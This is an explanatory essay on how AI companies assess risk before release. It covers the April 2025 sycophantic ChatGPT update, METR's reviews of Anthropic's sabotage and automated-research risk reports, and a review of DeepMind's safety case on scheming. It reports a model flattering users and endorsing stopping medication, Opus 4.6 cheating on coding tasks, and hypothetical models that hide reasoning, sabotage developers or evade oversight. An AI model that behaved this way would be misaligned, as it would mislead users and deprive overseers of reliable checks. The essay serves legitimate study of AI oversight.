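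Independence is hard to achieve, however. Kent had warned that limits from cosmic rays still rely on theory, so an error in the theory could invalidate both kinds of argument. If the second argument failed in one of every ten cases where the first failed, the second term would fall only to one in ten million, a tenfold improvement instead of the thousandfold improvement from full independence.

RHIC and the LHC have since run for years without harm, as nearly everyone expected. This is only weak evidence that the original arguments were good, because a collider with a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth would almost certainly have run safely too.

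## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version praised almost anything people told it. Users complained at once, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could test the complaint by typing in a terrible idea and reading the reply, whereas critics of particle colliders could only argue about what might happen.

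Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, the tendency of an AI model to tell users what pleases them even when it is false or bad for them. A sycophantic model may flatter users, drop a correct answer when they disagree, or side with them in every quarrel. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) admits that the April model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

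### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". VentureBeat (2025) reported that by Sunday he was writing that the last couple of updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying".

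Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called that explanation "relatively thin" but compared the longer account of 2 May to a good post-mortem on a computer outage (Willison, 2025).

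Users had meanwhile been posting ChatGPT's replies online. When one said he was going to stop taking his medication, the answer began "I am so proud of you", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025). Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) recounts that ChatGPT appeared to reassure a user who claimed to have saved a toaster at the cost of three cows and two cats. VentureBeat reported that ChatGPT called one user's joke business, selling "shit on a stick", genius and worth a $30,000 investment. When another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

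People share the worst replies they get, so we can't tell from these examples how often such replies occurred. Some of the users were also pretending, but that hardly weakens the evidence, because someone who really had an eating disorder could have typed the same words and received much the same answer.

### How training may have rewarded flattery

OpenAI starts with a model trained on a huge amount of text, then trains it further on examples of good answers. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. These signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

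OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company has not published the weights, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 0.9 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal counts for 70 per cent of the total, the scores are

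frank: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78
flattering: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62

and training favours frankness. Now suppose that engineers make three changes, each of which lowers the primary signal's share by 10 percentage points. Any one of them alone leaves the frank reply ahead, by 0.74 to 0.66. All three together reduce the share to 40 per cent, and the flattering reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. This matches OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the combination may have tipped the balance.

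Users' thumbs ratings may explain the sudden change in April better than they explain sycophancy in general. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three openly documented models after each stage of training. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after learning from example answers as at the end of training. Training on people's preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models were small and had not learned from ChatGPT's users, so the result does not refute OpenAI's explanation. But it suggests that a company could discard the thumbs ratings and still have a sycophantic model. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist, told Fortune (2025) during the episode that fully solving the problem would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

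### Four checks before launch

As OpenAI describes it, the update went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it examined | Result in April |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model "felt" to experienced staff who talked to it at length | Some testers thought it slightly off |
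| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Small A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a few users who received the new version | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mainly on users who want to do harm, but a sycophantic model can hurt well-meaning users just by agreeing with them.

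A deeper problem with the A/B test was that its good result was no evidence against the objection. People like flattery, so a sycophantic model should do well when a company measures how much people like it. The good result was therefore at least as likely if the objection was right as if it was wrong. OpenAI had also added thumbs ratings to the training and used them among its measures in A/B tests, so the test partly measured whether the model had learned what OpenAI had just trained it to do.

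### What OpenAI's staff knew

The risk of sycophancy was already known. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that a researcher had identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and that Anthropic, a rival company, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. In one simple and widely used test of this kind, a user describes his background and beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports, and researchers count how often it picks the one the user would like. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that people often prefer well-written sycophantic replies, an obvious warning to anyone planning to train a model on users' ratings.

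OpenAI had done its own research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. Its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI says that staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", but that the research had not yet become part of the launch process.

Warnings also came from users. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. As with the hospitals' reports about the Therac-25, users encountered the problem before the product's makers understood it.

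The most direct warning came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team tried the version that OpenAI later released, known internally as HH, and found it too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team used the word on Slack but not in its test results. Neither source is ideal, because the employees spoke after the outcome of the launch was known and OpenAI was explaining its own mistake.

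The accounts agree that OpenAI's leaders decided to launch HH knowing that some expert testers had doubts about it. They had considered whether subjective impressions were enough to hold back a model with good test results. Four employees said that users had preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily, a measure that had become important to the product team.

The testers' doubts were a reason to run a sycophancy test, because they had used the model at length and were reporting on something the company's metrics did not measure. Preferring numbers to impressions is often sensible, since testers can dislike a change merely because it is unfamiliar. A company that let any uneasy employee stop a launch would release very little, but running a test would have been a much smaller step than cancelling the update.

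### Three states at once

Researchers at OpenAI had noticed the general danger, but their knowledge did not reach the people deciding on the launch in a usable form, such as a test score. Those people answered the objection by assuming, without testing it, that a model users liked was serving them well. They had plenty of data, but it could not have shown that the assumption was wrong, so they had not really anticipated the objection.

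After the complaints, OpenAI knew that the problem was real and accepted some of it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version it restored, GG, was one of the "last couple of" updates that Altman had just called too sycophantic. GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding that the company did not want to lose. OpenAI told the public that users now had a version with "more balanced" responses, which may well have been true compared with HH, but it did not say that GG had the same fault. The company did adjust GG's system prompt, which it later said has a more limited effect than further training.

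### Did OpenAI change?

OpenAI promised to include sycophancy tests in its launch process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Its strongest commitment was to block a launch if indirect measurements or testers' impressions indicated problems with the model's behaviour, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

GPT-5, the next major model, was released in August 2025 and gave good evidence of progress. During training, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, reports that the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users. Outside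 evidence matters more, because OpenAI had trained the model against its own measure of sycophancy and should have expected that measure to improve. A Stanford team found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations.

Outsiders can learn less about sycophancy from OpenAI's later documents. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes tests for emotional reliance and mental health that OpenAI added in October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. These tests cover some of the worst harms that sycophancy can cause. But *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026, has no section on sycophancy, so readers cannot tell from it whether OpenAI still tests for sycophancy privately.

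The same card describes a decision similar to the one in April 2025. In simulated conversations about self-harm that OpenAI had deliberately made difficult, the share of replies that broke its rules rose from 3.3 per cent in the previous model to 9.9 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in bad responses during online tests. This was a better reason than the one it had for releasing HH, since the online tests looked for harmful replies and not just for satisfied users. The release is still hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to let indirect measurements block a launch even when live tests look good. OpenAI had already said in its card for GPT-5.3 Instant, an earlier model, that it would investigate why its offline and online results on self-harm disagreed.

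*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), an independent study, compared models from several companies on personal and workplace conflicts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was low to intermediate, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most sycophantic. The comparison can't show how much ChatGPT has improved since 2025, but it does show that the problem is not unique to OpenAI.

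Commercial pressure also remained. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

Lawsuits provide weaker evidence about whether OpenAI kept its promises. In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven suits alleged that the company had released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and manipulative (Associated Press, 2025). Tech Justice Law, an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October 2026. These are allegations, and many concern months of conversations with models other than HH. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. He died two weeks before the April update, so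 HH cannot have contributed, and his parents' case is about the safety of earlier versions.

### Problems that appear only in wide use

OpenAI also argued that its tests will never catch everything, and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone. This is true of rare failures. If 500 million people each send ten messages a week, a failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages will happen 25,000 times a week, but a tester who reads a few thousand replies will probably never see it.

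The argument is much less convincing for the April update, because users found the flattery almost immediately. Even if only one reply in 100 had been badly sycophantic, a tester who read 500 replies would have had a better than 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one. OpenAI's testers did notice that something was wrong. Wide use made the problem impossible to ignore, but it was not needed to discover it.

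Some harms take longer to appear. Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted almost 50 people who went through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine ended up in hospital. Some users had talked to it for hours a day over weeks or months. A test of single replies could easily miss how such a conversation develops.

OpenAI has since found a way to learn, before a launch, some of what it would otherwise learn from wide use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's reply and having the new model write its own. Staff can then look for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how common they will be. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Some errors were much larger. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release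 by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times more common than they had predicted. The method can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Because it replaces only one reply, it also doesn't reproduce weeks of mutual encouragement between a user and a chatbot.

The researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from a public collection. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. An outside tester with early access to a model could therefore run a useful version of this check without seeing anyone's private chats.

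## Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports (2025–2026)

OpenAI's staff judged the April update themselves, and the public learned how only after the launch went wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets outsiders read some of its safety arguments, including passages it withholds from the public, and publish their criticisms. These reviewers work for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. They have usually agreed with Anthropic about how much danger its models pose, but have found serious faults in its reasoning.

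In its risk reports, Anthropic states how much risk its models pose and why it believes so. METR's reviews cover two dangers. One is that a misaligned model, meaning one with unintended goals, might sabotage its developers' work. The other is that AI might take over so much research that technology, including AI itself, advances faster than people can control it.

METR's access varied, and so did Anthropic's power to redact METR's text, meaning to remove information before publication.

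| Review | Subject | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, an internal review of it, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Checked it before publication and changed nothing |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report, a draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor point |
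| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | A private supplement, including the questions in a staff survey | Could redact or veto; removed nothing |
| October 2026 | Misalignment | Internal version of the August 2026 report only | Could redact or veto; removed nothing |
| November 2026 | Automated research and the pace of progress | Private report, internal data, about 15 interviews | Could redact; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

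### The pilot review

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models, acting on their own, would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. It examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model tampering with later models' training data or planting weaknesses in code for them to exploit. It also argued more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complicated tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

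METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the conclusion but argued that the claim about hidden reasoning was too broad. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, so people have a chance to notice bad intentions. METR pointed out that a model might conceal a goal out of something like instinct, without writing anything down. Training could encourage this if it penalised the model for writing suspicious thoughts.

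METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including several about how it had trained the model's written reasoning. Anthropic replied that training had put negligible pressure on that reasoning. METR's request for details prompted the company to look further, and it found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. Until then, Anthropic had only assumed that it had dealt with the problem.

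Some of METR's other checks were limited. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to find out whether they would give the same ones, but it completed only one interview before publishing. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR judged the few redactions in Anthropic's report reasonable because they covered technical details that could plausibly help competitors.

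### Opus 4.6 and sabotage

In February 2026 Anthropic again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, this time for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* again agreed, though it raised two main objections.

Anthropic had tested the model's behaviour largely in invented scenarios. METR expected the model to recognise many of these as artificial, so its good behaviour might reveal little about how it would act elsewhere. METR also knew of milder misbehaviour, some of which Anthropic had missed in its assessment. On one set of long programming tasks, for example, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 per cent of METR's runs.

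The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. It relied mainly on a small survey of its own staff, which METR did not think would reliably detect a dangerous new ability.

METR (2026) also wrote that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic's report could not have contained that evidence, and METR relied on such evidence even more in its next review.

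### The staff survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of AI research by itself and was not very close to being able to. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it understood AI research best. It therefore concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

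Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were too easy to show Opus 4.6's limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether modest improvements to the model's tools and supporting software could enable it to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed they could.

Three people had initially said such a replacement was likely within three months, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

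But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR privately that this person "was clearly answering something different", but still reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. The original version of the May review, which METR recommends reading, treats this as a significant fault because Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR suggested saying instead that one participant had not directly answered and that the other 15, after follow-up, had put the chance below 50 per cent. Despite its special access, METR had made the same mistake in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers.

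An updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, keeps several complaints but leaves out the one about the missing answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

METR's most damaging criticism concerned the survey's answer options. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1 per cent had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 40 per cent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 per cent, Anthropic could still truthfully have reported that none of them thought the model would meet the threshold, even though a 40 per cent chance is not very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 per cent or letting people write in any number.

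Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. The follow-ups could correct a mistaken "yes" but not a mistaken "no", so they could only reduce the number of worrying answers. METR thought employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than when filling in a form. It had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed these five employees hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

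The wording may have pushed answers the same way. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, the level of danger Anthropic was trying to rule out. In the opening line, Anthropic told employees that their answers would be one of the main inputs to that decision. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR considered the small sample only a minor fault. Even if Anthropic had chosen its 16 people at random and all had immediately said "no", about 17 per cent of its researchers could have disagreed, since a sample of that size would miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time (0.83¹⁶). Asking more people would reduce that uncertainty, but would not help if most of them were wrong in the same way. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects on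 their own work. It especially doubted that employees could judge the most a model might achieve after spending little time with it.

### Acceleration without full automation

METR also objected to how Anthropic inferred the level of risk from the survey. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people decided only what to study, research would not be fully automated, but AI could still start improving much faster. For instance, if deciding what to study had been a tenth of the work and AI did the rest in almost no time, a project would take about a tenth as long. Experiments also take computing time, so the actual speedup would be smaller, but it could still be large enough to cause the harms Anthropic was worried about.

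Anthropic left this possibility out of its argument. AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 similarly covered hardware failures but not programming errors. The comparison is a little harsh, because Anthropic was already monitoring how fast its models improved and shared some of the results with METR. It had evidence about acceleration but based its conclusion on the claim that AI couldn't replace its researchers.

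METR recommended tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as improvements in the efficiency of Anthropic's methods and its spending on different parts of AI research.

### Rejecting the support but not the conclusion

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it judged the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this", and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic's private answers helped, but METR still needed evidence from outside the company. Its own tests suggested that the model could not do research in key fields by itself. The model had also been in public use for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous branch of science.

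Criticizing the evidence for a conclusion is different from rejecting the conclusion, which requires evidence that it is false. Adrian Kent objected to the limits that physicists had calculated from cosmic rays, but he did not dispute their theoretical case that the collider was safe. Similarly, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but found the company's evidence inadequate. Someone who heard only about the criticism might think that METR considered the model dangerous, and someone who heard only about the agreement might think that the report was sound.

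A poorly supported conclusion is a problem even when it is right. Much of the evidence that persuaded METR appeared only after Anthropic had released the model, so it could not have justified the release. The evidence also concerned Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and METR noted that its verdict did not cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. If Anthropic used the same kind of survey for a later model, it might get the same reassuring result even if that model was dangerous.

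Public use also provides no evidence about a model that is never released. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### Had AI doubled the pace of progress?

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July, and raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the misalignment section in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. The main dispute was about automated research, specifically the possibility that METR had said in May was missing.

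Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of its models, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version that took effect in July. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR calls this an early warning threshold, so a company could cross it while the risk of catastrophe is still low. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic or see the unredacted text.

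In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

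METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the early warning threshold by then. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from numbers in the private version of the risk report that progress had sped up 1.97 times by one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

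METR's argument was stronger. If the best estimate is 1.97 and the error is symmetrical, with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is about a 46 per cent chance that the true figure exceeds 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, perhaps by a lot. Its public wording was therefore defensible as a best guess, but it left out how close the guess was to the threshold and how easily it could be wrong.

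#### METR's own estimate

On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it for 11 weeks. They studied internal records and interviewed staff, but did not try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier pace.

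Part of the evidence came from an index that combines scores on many tests of AI ability. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

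Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an Anthropic system card had given an estimate of about 1.7 shortly before, and that adding the newest internal models raised it to about 1.9. Someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump in ability instead of a lasting increase in pace.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it by October 2026, with substantial uncertainty, and that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share.

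In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it does not contradict an overall factor of two. Cotra points out that AI progress depends on computing power as well as on better methods, so doubling the overall pace might require researchers to find better methods two to three times as fast. They also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, and only labour increases, output rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work

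2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times as fast

just to double overall progress. Cotra thinks the true figure is nearer ten, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

Outsiders could have predicted some of this. In July, Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He based this on Anthropic's public statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and by Cotra's reasoning, doubling researchers' output would speed up overall progress by much less than a factor of two.

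#### Whether Anthropic had met its threshold

Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the line. This is plausible, but METR's estimate does not quite settle the matter, because the policy uses a different baseline. METR compared the current pace with a period when AI was already giving some help, so the acceleration since before AI helped much could be greater. On the other hand, METR warned that its baseline period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, and the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace. The cause matters too. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to

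1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times

its earlier level. Whether that is enough depends on how strictly one reads "plausibly attributable".

In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, Anthropic could declare the threshold met without conceding METR's claim about the July models.

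### What Anthropic had already conceded in private

Before METR published any objection, Anthropic had investigated whether AI had doubled its pace of research. Its private report conceded the main point, that AI might already have more than doubled it. Insiders had therefore anticipated the objection by August, but the public could not tell from Anthropic's wording how much doubt remained.

Anthropic had made smaller concessions in earlier reviews. It told METR about the employee who had not answered the survey's key question. In March it also disclosed that an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

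These admissions count in Anthropic's favour, since it could have kept quiet. They also show how much a public report can leave out without containing anything false. Someone who read only the August report would probably have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic did.

### The redactions

In March METR had found that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions, but by November they had a large influence. METR reported that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say when a redaction mattered to a finding, and it published a table describing in general terms what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld evidence included estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, details of what might slow further progress,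 and forecasts for future models. In May METR had recommended tracking the first of these.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If the redacted evidence shows how to make AI research faster, publishing it could worsen the problem that METR was investigating. But withholding it also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves. The NSA's silence about the design of DES was hard to interpret for much the same reason.

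Depending on the analysis, the published index scores are compatible with almost no acceleration or with nearly a tripling of the pace. METR settled on roughly a doubling, partly because of evidence it could not share, so outsiders have to treat that estimate largely as a well-informed judgement they cannot fully check. METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted by Brinsa).

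There are some reasons to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it used the company's models free of charge. It disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. However, Anthropic controlled which questions METR could pursue. Midway through the review, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this.

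Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all. He suggested that Congress subpoena the full text. In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote on 27 November to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne asked for the complete report by 4 December or an explanation of each redaction.

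White (2026) refused on the day of the deadline, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She did not explain the redactions individually. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, calling this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

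Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of the public version, but argued that this was no reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

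## An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming

METR could read some of Anthropic's private evidence, but the outsiders who reviewed a safety argument by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had little more than the published text. They found gaps that DeepMind had not mentioned, but could not tell whether DeepMind had filled them in private.

An AI model is scheming when it covertly pursues aims that its developers do not share. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), by Mary Phuong and eight colleagues, argues that DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming. The paper presents this as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. DeepMind did not try to show that the model had good intentions, because a scheming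 model might behave well whenever it expected people to be watching.

### DeepMind's argument

The safety case is about two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of one's own situation. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and as much stealth as the most skilled humans.
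2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both are true, the model can't cause severe harm even if it wants to.

DeepMind cited what it called expert consensus that a scheming model would need situational awareness. To argue that the model would also need stealth, it compared the model to an employee. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

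The evidence for the second premise came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one of these tests, in which an agent has to write more than its settings allow, so it must notice the limit and change it. Phuong and her colleagues called Gemini 2.5 Pro "almost certainly incapable" of such harm because it did badly on the tests.

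### How the reviewers worked

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined the argument step by step. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, listed the paper that year. The review took a team of six about four person-months. Most of the authors belonged to a taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, and the others came from City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI. The group had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and AI testing, though some members had never worked on a safety case.

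Phuong clarified the main claim for the reviewers before they started, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from public documents.

They used a method called Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to develop, so he had a stake in showing that it worked. The method breaks a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step. Suppose a landlord claims that a lift can safely carry eight people because it passed a test with a 700-kilogram load. The argument assumes that eight people weigh less than that, and one defeater is that they may have luggage. The landlord must answer every doubt or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

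Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters in an appendix and mark ten as doubts that DeepMind had already noted. Noting them was unusually candid for a company's safety argument, and the reviewers praised it. DeepMind wrote that its doubts were important but that the case would hold for the near future. According to the reviewers, however, it didn't estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

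### Is exceptional stealth necessary?

The most important new objection was to the comparison with employees. DeepMind's diagram of the argument includes the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm" and lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence. Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph about what oversight had prevented in the past.

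The reviewers offered two counterexamples in which faulty software caused serious damage without any stealth. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

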